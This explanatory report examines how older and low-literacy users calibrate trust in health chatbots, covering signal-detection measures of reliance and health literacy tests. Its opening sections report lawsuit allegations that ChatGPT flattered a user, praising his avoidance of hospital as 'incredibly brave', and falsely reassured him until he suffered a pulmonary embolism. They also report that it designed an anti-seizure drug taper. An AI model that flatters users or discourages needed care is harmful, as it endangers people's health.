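# How older and low-literacy users calibrate trust in conversational AI for health

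## Health chatbots, older users and users with low literacy

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in conversation, by text or voice. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, test results and prescriptions, and the right and wrong answers they get look much alike. Some of these people are old, read poorly or know little about health. It is an open question whether they trust the answers too much, too little, or about as well as everyone else.

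On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. Winters alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*, 2026).

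The fullest account is Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which Winters's lawyers wrote, so everything in it is one side's allegation. The lawyers say Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 to ask about geography, politics and the Bible, and gradually moved on to his own health. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, the reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. The lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer. On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to break off a sermon. He took leave and spent the following weeks mostly in a recliner. ChatGPT's replies attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heartbeat and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay where he was. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for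 not going to hospital, the reply called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before the crisis he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the reply described this as "not something dangerous". On 13 July he called 911. Hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs, which his doctors blamed on his lack of movement.

Winters is 55, has two master's degrees and is married to a registered nurse. He had spent long hours reading medical literature. Nothing in the complaint suggests he reads poorly, and he would count as an older adult only in studies that set the cutoff at 50, so his case is not evidence of how older or less literate people behave. If the allegations are true, though, being educated and living with a nurse are not enough to protect someone. By his lawyers' account, he had also gone from doctor to doctor since 2022 while they largely dismissed his symptoms, which may partly explain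 why a program that always gave him an answer appealed to him.

### How a chat assistant produces an answer

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first adjust the settings until the function predicts an enormous body of writing well. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own replies, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, often hundreds of times.

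Many current assistants can also work through intermediate steps before answering, search the web, or draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to include material from earlier conversations in April 2025, and Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT then used the religious language of Winters's Bible studies when answering his medical questions.

Suppose a user types that he has a tender spot in his groin and has been sitting for weeks. The reply might begin "This is most likely a strained muscle" or "This could be a clot in a deep vein, and a doctor should see you today". Both sound as fluent and calm as a good patient leaflet, because the model learned that manner from the same writing. Training does favour true statements, often strongly, but the model has only the man's description and cannot examine his leg. If the more comforting sentence is the more probable continuation,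 he will usually get it.

A person who is guessing tends to give it away by hesitating or getting the name of the drug wrong. A chatbot produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, with the same correct spelling and confident tone. It may express doubt, but that comes from the same process and is only as informative as the training has made it. Training on user ratings can make this worse, since people often like replies that agree with them and a model can learn to agree. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär argues that users overestimate these systems' competence because the answers resemble human reasoning.

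### Why health answers are hard to check

People who ask a chatbot a health question seldom find out quickly whether the answer was good, as they would with a recipe. They ask because they lack medical knowledge, and they would need that same knowledge to judge the answer. To see that dysautonomia is a doubtful explanation for a dizzy spell, for example, a user would have to know what else causes dizziness and which of those causes a doctor needs to rule out first. The answer also depends on what the user chooses to mention. If he leaves out that he has spent weeks in a recliner because it seems irrelevant, he can get an answer that is reasonable for the question he asked but dangerous for him.

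Feedback on health advice comes late, and some of it is misleading. Winters had his embolism more than five weeks after his first dizzy spell. In between, according to his own lawyers, emergency staff examined him and told him that he appeared stable, and he reported feeling better after stretches and breathing exercises from ChatGPT. He also had to crawl to the bathroom one day. At the end of June, a careful person in his position would have had evidence both that the advice was working and that it wasn't.

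Even when the outcome is clear, it is weak evidence of whether a chatbot's advice was good. Most minor symptoms go away on their own, so reassurance tends to look right whether or not it was well founded. Suppose that 2 in every 100 episodes of a symptom are dangerous. A program that always answered "nothing to worry about" would seem right in the other 98. A user who asked it about ten such episodes would have roughly an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of never seeing it fail. Users can just as easily mistake good advice for bad. If a chatbot sends someone with chest pain to hospital and the doctors find nothing, the advice may still have been correct, because the purpose was to rule out something serious.

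The cause of Winters's earlier episodes also remains uncertain, even in hindsight. In Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says that he had serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks. According to the complaint, his doctors said only that a series of smaller clots had "possibly" caused the earlier episodes.

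### Age, literacy, health literacy and digital skill

Discussions of who is at risk from bad answers often conflate four traits: older age, low general literacy, low health literacy and low digital skill. Low general literacy means difficulty with written text on any subject. Low health literacy means difficulty finding, understanding, appraising and using health information, which takes more than reading. Low digital skill means difficulty using the device and the program, including trouble opening the app, wording a question or realizing that one can ask another.

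A retired nurse of 80 may read well and know that a swollen calf after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot. If a chatbot gave her the wrong dose of a blood thinner, she might well notice. But she may never have used a chatbot, and may assume that its tidy paragraphs come straight from a medical reference book. Some of what she learned on the wards will also be out of date.

Another example is a 35-year-old man who reads with difficulty. He has had a smartphone all his adult life and would need less than a minute to set the app to read its answers aloud. But a four-paragraph reply about his son's fever is hard for him to read, and the advice on when to go to hospital may not come until the fourth paragraph. A link to a clinical guideline would help the nurse but not him. He may still know a good deal about fevers from looking after his son through several of them.

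The best recent international figures on how age and literacy overlap come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults have low skills, meaning a score in the bottom two of six bands in either literacy or numeracy. The share is 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. These adults typically struggle to find one plainly stated fact in a short text or to fill in a basic form. They are also markedly less likely than adults with middling skills to report good health, so they may have more reason than most to ask health questions, even though they find the answers hardest to read.

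The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* puts the share of adults with low scores in literacy alone at 26%. That figure understates how many adults may have difficulty checking a chatbot's answers. The OECD classes comparing several pieces of information for credibility as a Level 3 skill, two levels above the low-scoring group, and about 57% of adults score below Level 3. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports that 60% of graduates of universities and other tertiary courses reach Level 3, compared with 12% of people who did not finish upper secondary school. The other 40% of graduates would not usually be described as having low literacy. The test texts at Level 3 are often long and dense, so a person who scores below it might still manage with a short chat reply.

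In the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?*, 43% of adults aged 55 to 65 have low literacy or numeracy skills, compared with 24% of those aged 16 to 25. The gap by education is wider, with low skills among 54% of adults without upper secondary education and 16% of tertiary graduates. Only about a third of the low-skilled adults in the survey are 55 or over, so a chatbot warning aimed at the over-55s would miss the other two-thirds. Most of the 55-to-65-year-olds who saw it would not have low skills.

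The OECD sorted low-skilled adults aged 25 and over into three groups by background. The largest, at 43%, consists mainly of older people born in the country, most of whose parents had little schooling. The second, about a fifth of the total, consists mostly of migrants who took the test in a language other than their mother tongue, and 30% of this group have a tertiary qualification. They may struggle more with the language of the test than with reading, and a chatbot that answers in their own language might remove much of that difficulty. The third group, at least a third of the total, is the youngest on average. Nearly all its members are native speakers, few have parents with little schooling, and the OECD has no firm explanation for their low scores. The man of 35 could belong to any of the three groups, though the first is the least likely.

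It is harder to say how much age itself contributes to low skills. After allowing for education, migration and family background, the OECD finds no significant gap in low skills between older and younger adults in Sweden, New Zealand or the Slovak Republic, but a gap of more than 20 percentage points in Chile, Estonia and Korea. Such large differences between countries suggest that the schooling each generation received matters a good deal. The OECD points out that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effects of schooling from those of growing older.

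The survey also has an upper age limit of 65, where many studies of older adults begin, so it would exclude the 80-year-old nurse. It has no scale for health literacy or digital skill, and its figures do not show how those two traits overlap with the others.

"Older adults" is a loose label, and researchers set its lower limit at 50, 60 or 65. A sample of over-50s can include a project manager who works with software all day and a 92-year-old widow who has never owned a computer, with different schooling and health. People who were 65 in 2023 will also bring their computer habits with them when they turn 75 in 2033, so a finding about today's 75-year-olds may not hold for them.

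### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on the assistant, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, such as accepting it, acting on it, or putting off other help because of it. Trust and reliance do not always match. A person may think poorly of chatbots but follow one's advice on a Sunday night because they cannot reach a doctor, or rate chatbots highly and still call a pharmacist before taking any medicine.

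Overreliance means accepting or acting on wrong answers. It can lead a person to take the wrong medicine, stop the right one, or stay at home while a treatable condition gets worse. The Winters suit alleges the last of these. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarises a second suit against OpenAI, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

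Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring answers that are right and would have helped. Its harm is harder to see, since people rarely sue over good advice they ignored. A man whose arm has suddenly gone weak may read, correctly, that he should call an ambulance, and decide that the advice is exaggerated. More often the loss is small, as when a patient waiting three weeks for an appointment never gets a sound explanation of her new tablets. Yarza Navarro-Schär notes that distrust often follows an error the user has already seen, and that older people have more reason to turn to a chatbot because they tend to have more health questions and can face barriers to seeing a doctor. Turning away from a mostly reliable assistant could harm someone with few other places to ask more than it would harm the nurse, who can ring a former colleague. A warning that leads such a person to reject wrong answers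 may also lead them to reject right ones.

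## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Researchers studied misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought that work together, and much of the later writing about trust in AI borrows its terms. Some of its cases involve too much trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Others involve too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they offered.

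### Trust that matches the system

The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour is central to Lee and See's account. They use the word trust for situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A woman of 78 may trust a chatbot and intend to ask it about her new tablets, but give up because she has forgotten her password. A researcher who counted only how often she used it would wrongly conclude that she distrusted it.

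Calibration, in their account, is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which many later writers call undertrust.

Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose one chatbot gets 95% of health questions right and another gets 60%, and a man rates his trust in them at 80 and 78 out of 100. His average trust, 79, is close to their average accuracy, 77.5, but his resolution is poor because his trust differs by only 2 points while their accuracy differs by 35.

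Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system's work or a particular time. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to explain what cholesterol is but distrust it on drug doses. A user with high temporal specificity also adjusts that trust as conditions change. Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT's reminders to see a doctor became rarer over time. If so, he would have needed to trust its later replies less than its earlier ones.

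Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the assistant is for a particular user on a particular kind of question. An assistant's reliability can vary with who is asking and how they word the question.

### Judging reliability from cues

Nobody can see a chatbot's reliability directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that people infer it from cues. For a chatbot, these include its tone, its layout, any links or warnings, the company's name and what other people say about it.

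On this model, an accurate judgement requires a relevant cue, meaning one that goes with reliability. The cue must also be available to the user, who must detect it and give it the right weight. Each of these four conditions can fail separately. A test of the chatbot's accuracy on drug interactions would be relevant, but few users will see one. A warning in pale grey type is available, but a person with poor eyesight may miss it. A user who treats a fluent, confident tone as strong evidence gives it too much weight, because a chatbot uses the same tone for true and false sentences. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. Trust typically falls once people check the references, but someone who reads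 with difficulty is less likely to check them.

Many cues come second-hand. A daughter who tells her father that a chatbot is excellent may be basing that judgement on a year of asking it to draft emails. Schlicker and colleagues point out that such reports save effort but depend on the other person's standards, which the listener may not know.

They also distinguish an accurate judgement from a justified one. A user can notice every cue, weigh each sensibly and still trust a wrong answer, because nothing on the screen showed that it was wrong. So when an experiment finds that older or less literate people accept many wrong answers, poor judgement is only one possible explanation. The cues may have been useless to everyone, so these groups should be compared with other users on the same answers.

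A user who knows that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong still has to decide whether the answer she is reading is one of them.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

According to Schlicker and colleagues, researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean at least three things: an accurate perception of how trustworthy a system is, a level of trust that matches the system's measured accuracy, and the habit of accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The third is a behaviour, and it is the easiest to count because each answer is right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it.

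| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Two error rates follow from the table:

Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Each rate depends on both how well the person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how ready they are to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a medical example. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that they often classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because some were readier than others to call an image abnormal, which is a different problem from being unable to see the abnormality.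 *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in an AI system's output.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts any answer whose impression passes a certain threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Let H be the share of right answers the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Then:

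Discrimination: d' = z(H) − z(F)

Acceptance bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A d' of 0 means that the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, and higher values mean better discrimination. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance and a positive c a leaning towards rejection. (Some researchers count a caught error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.)

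Suppose a chatbot gives three users the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Ruth accepts 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Omar accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Vera accepts 10% of each.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 76 | 19 | 95% | 5% | 0 | −1.64 |
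| Omar | 72 | 6 | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Vera | 8 | 2 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1.28 |

Vera is no better than Ruth at spotting an error, and she rejects 72 answers that would have helped her, but a study that reported only overreliance would rank her as the safest of the three. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They propose mixing in true but surprising statements and scoring responses to those too.

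Overall accuracy is misleading in the other direction. Ruth makes the right decision on 77 answers (76 accepted and 1 rejected), Omar on 86 and Vera on 26. Ruth looks almost as good as Omar only because the chatbot is usually right, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes splitting a user's losses into those from following advice too often or too seldom and those from failing to tell good advice from bad. Under a similar split that counts all errors equally, Vera could go from 26 right decisions to 80 by accepting all advice, so encouragement would help her a great deal. She could get the last 20 right only by getting better at telling good advice from bad. Encouragement would hardly help Omar, who would gain about one more right decision by being slightly readier to accept advice.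 His other 13 errors come from imperfectly telling good advice from bad.

Paul accepts 78% of both right and wrong answers, or about 62 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Omar also accepts 78 answers in all. If each man rated his trust by how often he accepts the chatbot's answers, both would say "78 out of 100", close to its true reliability of 80%, even though Omar's d' is 1.81 and Paul's is 0.

A group average can hide poor calibration in individuals. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, and half of a sample accept 95% of its answers while the other half accept 65%, the average acceptance rate matches the assistant's accuracy even though no individual's rate does. People who are disposed to trust automation are also not necessarily worse at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4%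 of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This is a single surprising result, but it is a reason not to infer gullibility from a high trust score.

These measures need enough right and wrong answers. An experiment with older adults might show each person eight answers, two of them wrong. A participant who rejects both wrong answers has an F of 0, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues set out, adds 0.5 to the count of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong answers, giving 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17%. Researchers can learn little about any one person from so few answers, though they can learn something about a group. The formulas also assume that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no decisions alone, so a careful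 study would ask people how sure they are.

### When one error outweighs many

Health errors differ in how much harm they cause, but the measures so far count them all the same. One accepted wrong answer about chest pain may do more harm than dozens about dry skin. If Omar's six accepted errors all concern moisturiser, he may lose a few weeks and the price of some cream. But a user who accepts only one in 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 5%, could die if that answer is about chest pain.

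The harm a wrong answer could do also affects how sure a user should be before accepting it. Let B be what the user gains by accepting a right answer rather than rejecting it, and C what the user loses by accepting a wrong one. The user should accept an answer when the chance that it is right exceeds C ÷ (B + C). For dry skin, B and C might be about equal, which puts the threshold at about 50%. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is only indigestion, C might be 50 times B, which raises the threshold to about 98%.

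Peh and colleagues give the equivalent formula for the best acceptance threshold in signal detection terms. If Omar's discrimination and the chatbot's 80% accuracy are held fixed, the formula implies that he should accept about 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones about dry skin. For reassurance about chest pain, he should accept only about 31% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. His underreliance rate for that reassurance would then be 69%, which is high but would be sensible if rejecting the reassurance meant seeing a doctor.

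The harm from wrongly trusting or rejecting an answer depends on what the answer recommends as well as on the topic. If the chatbot tells the same man to call an ambulance, rejecting the answer is the dangerous choice. Being cautious about chatbots in general would therefore protect him in the first case but endanger him in this one.

### What studies record

Most surveys record trust ratings. These are cheap to collect and fairly easy to give, but it is often unclear what they measure. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It combines statements about the system's qualities ("The system has integrity"), trust itself ("I can trust the system") and familiarity ("I am familiar with the system"). A person's trust in a system need not match their familiarity with it. If older people have used chatbots less, they could score lower on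 such a scale through unfamiliarity alone.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Yarza Navarro-Schär describes how overtrust and undertrust are distributed across the lifespan as an open question. Comparing average trust across age groups cannot answer it, because identifying overtrust or undertrust requires a measure of how reliable the AI's answers were.

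Other studies ask whether people intend to follow an answer. This is closer to behaviour, but participants are usually imagining an illness, and their replies also depend on the stakes. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from ChatGPT, and 11% of those who used such tools described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One reported trusting the information completely when it was "ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. This respondent was probably describing a higher bar for acting on an answer, because an answer is not less likely to be true just because the question matters, although important questions may be harder. Ryser and colleagues treat such replies as evidence of calibration, but they did not compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received.

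A third kind of study measures whether people intend to verify an answer, for example with a doctor or an official website. A stronger intention to verify is not always better, since checking takes time and some people have nobody to ask. It would be more useful to measure whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a trial of on-screen safety cues among Chinese adults aged 60 and over. They calculated a "trust calibration index" by standardising each participant's intention to rely on the AI's answers and intention to verify them, then subtracting the verification score from the reliance score. Higher scores were meant to indicate a greater risk of overreliance.

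The index does not measure calibration. Yu and colleagues wrote the chatbot's answers conservatively and presented none as wrong, so participants had no wrong answers to accept or reject. That leaves half of the two-by-two table empty, making it impossible to calculate an overreliance rate or d'. A lower score might mean healthy caution or that people had become warier of sound advice, so Vera, who distrusts everything, could score extremely well.

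Calculating the index this way creates two further problems. Standardising sets the sample's average to zero, so a score of zero means "typical of these participants", even if they trust the chatbot far too much or too little. Subtraction also treats relying and verifying as opposites. Someone who intends to follow the advice once a pharmacist has confirmed it scores high on both intentions and ends up near zero, as does someone who intends to do neither. Yu and colleagues call the index exploratory and note that nobody had validated it. Their separate measure of verification intention is easier to interpret.

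Observed behaviour is the best evidence of reliance, but it can be misread. Suppose a woman wrongly believes she can take a double dose of her tablets after missing one, and a chatbot tells her the same. She accepts the wrong answer, but she might have doubled the dose without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that researchers cannot separate reliance from what people would have done anyway unless they take a measurement before giving the advice.

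Researchers commonly measure reliance by asking people for their own answer, showing them the AI's and letting them revise. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this method. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who started out right resisted incorrect advice (relative self-reliance). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, so these measures exclude such cases.

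This method suits a quiz better than a consultation. Many people ask a chatbot about a symptom because they don't have an answer, and making them commit to a guess first may change how they read the reply. The woman with the missed dose would also not be counted, even though the chatbot strengthened a dangerous belief. For safety, her final decision matters whether or not the chatbot caused it, so a good study would report both the final decision and the chatbot's effect on it.

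### When the user cannot check the answer

Researchers can ask doctors which health answers are right, but users at home often have no way to check. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment on how to explain the risks of chatbots, that this makes reliance on health answers hard to define and score. Most earlier experiments used tasks with a verifiable answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues suggest that for health questions, the real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all.

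A change to the earlier example shows how much functional specificity can help a person with little medical knowledge. Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers explain common conditions and 48 of them are right, while the other 50 concern drug doses and only 32 are right. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on either topic accepts every answer about common conditions and takes every question about doses to a pharmacist. She accepts 48 of the 80 right answers (60%) and 2 of the 20 wrong ones (10%). Her d' over the whole set is about 1.5, not far below Omar's, although she did not judge any answer individually.

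She has to know which topics to keep away from the chatbot, and she needs a pharmacist. If she had neither, the rule would either fail or leave her with no advice about doses. Health questions also don't always come up separately from other topics. According to his lawyers, Winters drifted into health questions from other subjects, so he may never have clearly decided to consult a chatbot about his health.

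Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on AI. This confidence is worth measuring, but it can be misplaced. To test calibration directly, researchers would ask people which of a mixed list of health questions they would take to a chatbot, then compare their choices with the chatbot's accuracy on each kind of question and the harm an error could do. They would also record what people did after reading an answer, because someone who cannot judge it but always calls a nurse before acting on it may make excellent final decisions.

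## What health literacy tests measure

Researchers who study how people with low health literacy use chatbots first have to decide who belongs in that group. Most use a short test or questionnaire. The best-known of these predate chatbots, and their developers had leaflets, forms and medicine labels in mind.

### Functional, interactive and critical health literacy

In 2000 the public health researcher Don Nutbeam divided health literacy into three levels. Functional health literacy is the basic reading and writing needed to use everyday health information, such as the instructions on a bottle of tablets. Interactive health literacy adds the thinking and social skills needed to get information from conversations and other sources and apply it as circumstances change. Critical health literacy is the ability to analyse information critically and use it to gain more control over one's life.

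Suppose a woman forgets her morning tablet and a chatbot tells her to take two at night. She needs functional health literacy to read the reply and count out the tablets. She needs interactive health literacy to mention her kidney disease, or to ask whether the advice is the same for every medicine. She needs critical health literacy to judge whether the advice is correct. She might compare it with the leaflet in the box, or realise that she cannot tell and ring a pharmacist.

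People don't always need the skills at one level to have those at the next. Someone who cannot read the leaflet can still ask whether the pharmacist is sure, while someone who could read it easily may never think to look at it.

### Reading words and filling gaps

The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) is a list of 66 medical words that a patient reads aloud while an examiner marks the pronunciation. It takes two to three minutes (Davis, Crouch and Long, *Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) Examiner’s Instruction Sheet*). Tufts Medicine, a US hospital group that keeps a catalogue of health literacy tests, lists four score bands, from third grade or below to ninth grade or above.

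A shorter version has seven words: behavior, exercise, menopause, rectal, antibiotics, anemia and jaundice. In *Personal Health Literacy Measurement Tools*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tells examiners to move on if a patient takes more than five seconds on a word. A patient who reads all seven counts as reading at high-school level, and one who reads only one to three may be unable to read a prescription label.

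Both versions test pronunciation, so a patient can score a point for "jaundice" without knowing that it turns the skin yellow. A different AHRQ test checks meaning as well. For example, after reading "kidney" aloud, the patient says whether "urine" or "fever" is more closely related to it.

In some clinics, the seven-word list also puts nearly all patients in the same category. In *Patient health literacy and cognitive impairment surveys highlight barriers to patient-provider communication*, 140 patients scored at high-school level and eight scored below it.

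The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) measures comprehension. Parker, Baker and colleagues built it from real hospital materials (*The test of functional health literacy in adults*, 1995). It has 50 reading items and 17 number items, and takes up to 22 minutes. The reading part has three passages, on preparing for an X-ray, patients' rights in a public insurance programme and consent to surgery. Every fifth to seventh word is missing, and the patient picks the right one from a few options. An invented example is "Do not eat anything after ___", with the choices "midnight", "doctor", "table" and "because". Scores run from 0 to 100, where 59 or less is inadequate, 60 to 74 is marginal and 75 or more is adequate.

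The short form, the S-TOFHLA, keeps two passages with 36 gaps and four of the number questions. *Development of a brief test to measure functional health literacy* (1999) gives a time limit of 12 minutes. Each gap is worth two points and each number question seven. Scores up to 53 indicate inadequate health literacy, 54 to 66 marginal and 67 or more adequate, according to Tufts Medicine's *Abbreviated Version of the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults*.

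### An ice-cream label

The Newest Vital Sign tests reading and arithmetic together. An interviewer hands over the nutrition label from a container of ice cream and asks six questions about it, which takes two to three minutes. Zero or one correct answer means at least a 50% chance of limited health literacy, two or three mean that limited health literacy is possible, and four to six almost always mean that health literacy is adequate (Weiss, 2018, *The Newest Vital Sign*).

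The second question is how much ice cream a person could have if they are allowed 60 grams of carbohydrates as a snack. The label, which *US Consumers’ Understanding of Nutrition Labels in 2013* (2017) reproduces, lists 30 grams of carbohydrate per serving, a serving size of half a cup and four servings per container. The person has to:

1. find the carbohydrate line and read off 30 grams per serving
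2. divide 60 by 30 to get two servings
3. find the serving size and multiply it by two to get one cup.

"Half the container" is also correct, because two servings are half of the container's four. Alabama Public Health's *Score Sheet for the Newest Vital Sign* also accepts any amount up to one cup. If the person answers "two servings", the interviewer has to ask how much that would be in a bowl. The arithmetic is easy, but the person has to remember the first result while looking for the next number.

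Persoskie, Hennessy and Nelson (2017) analysed answers to four of the test's six questions from a national postal survey of about 3,200 US adults. About 21% got the carbohydrate question wrong or left it blank. Among people without a high-school diploma, 54% answered it correctly, compared with 88% of people with a four-year degree. These figures are rough. Weiss warns that the test is valid only if an interviewer reads the questions aloud, because reading them is an extra task, but people answering at home could ask a relative for help.

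Someone with low health literacy on one test may have adequate health literacy on another. When the developers of the Newest Vital Sign compared it with TOFHLA, a score below four identified everyone whom TOFHLA classed as limited, but also 36% of those it classed as adequate, based on figures in Tufts Medicine's *Newest Vital Sign*. *Measuring Nutrition and Food Literacy in Adults* reports that the Newest Vital Sign has a correlation of about 0.6 with TOFHLA and 0.47 with REALM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two studies of "people with low health literacy" using different tests may therefore include rather different people.

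### Asking people to rate themselves

The quickest method is to ask people how often they need help to read written material from a doctor or pharmacy, as in the Single-Item Literacy Screener. Anyone who answers "sometimes", "often" or "always" counts as having inadequate health literacy. *Validation of the Assessments of Adult Health Literacy* reports that the question correctly identifies 54% of people with limited reading ability and 83% of people without it. In a group of 100 people that includes 20 poor readers, it would identify about 11 of the 20 and misclassify about 14 of the other 80.

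In 2004, Lisa Chew and colleagues proposed three questions that ask how often people have trouble learning about their condition because written information is hard to understand, how often they need help reading hospital materials, and how confident they are filling in medical forms. Each question has five possible answers. Researchers either add up the three scores or use one question alone, and they have not settled on a single cut-off. *Identifying Limited Health Literacy*, from the Center for Health Care Strategies, describes a four-question version that sorts people into limited, marginal and adequate health literacy.

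Some people need help reading because their eyesight is poor, and others hide that they read badly. A man whose wife has always dealt with the hospital letters may not think of that as help.

The European Health Literacy Survey questionnaire (HLS-EU) covers far more than reading. It lists 47 tasks and asks how easy each one is, from "very difficult" (1) to "very easy" (4). The tasks involve finding, understanding, judging or applying information about treatment, prevention or staying healthy. Researchers convert the average answer to a score from 0 to 50:

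Score = (average answer − 1) × 50 ÷ 3

A score of 25 or less on the 47-question questionnaire is inadequate, above 25 and up to 33 problematic, above 33 and up to 42 sufficient, and above 42 excellent. Someone who answers "fairly easy" to every question scores 33.3, which is sufficient. Changing one answer to "fairly difficult" lowers the score to 32.98, which is problematic. Researchers used the questionnaire in eight European countries in 2011 and classed 47% of people as having inadequate or problematic health literacy, a share that depends partly on where the cut-off falls.

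The survey also has a 16-question version. *Assessment of health literacy among older Finns* (Eronen, Paakkari and colleagues, 2018) used it in home interviews with 292 people aged 75. The survey's successor, HLS19, ran in 17 countries between 2019 and 2021 and has a 12-question form.

The Health Literacy Questionnaire, which Richard Osborne and colleagues published in 2013, has 44 items in nine scales. People rate how much they agree with some items and how difficult they find the tasks described in others. The scales include support from other people, finding one's way around the health system and appraising health information. Each scale has its own score, with no overall total or cut-off, so a person can score high in one area and low in another.

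### Age, memory and speed

Older people do worse on some of these tests than on others. In the US postal survey, people aged 18 to 34 averaged 3.00 correct answers out of four on the ice-cream label, compared with 2.85 at ages 50 to 64, 2.54 at 65 to 74 and 1.96 at 75 and over. Scores varied more by education, from 1.37 for people without a high-school diploma to 3.15 for graduates.

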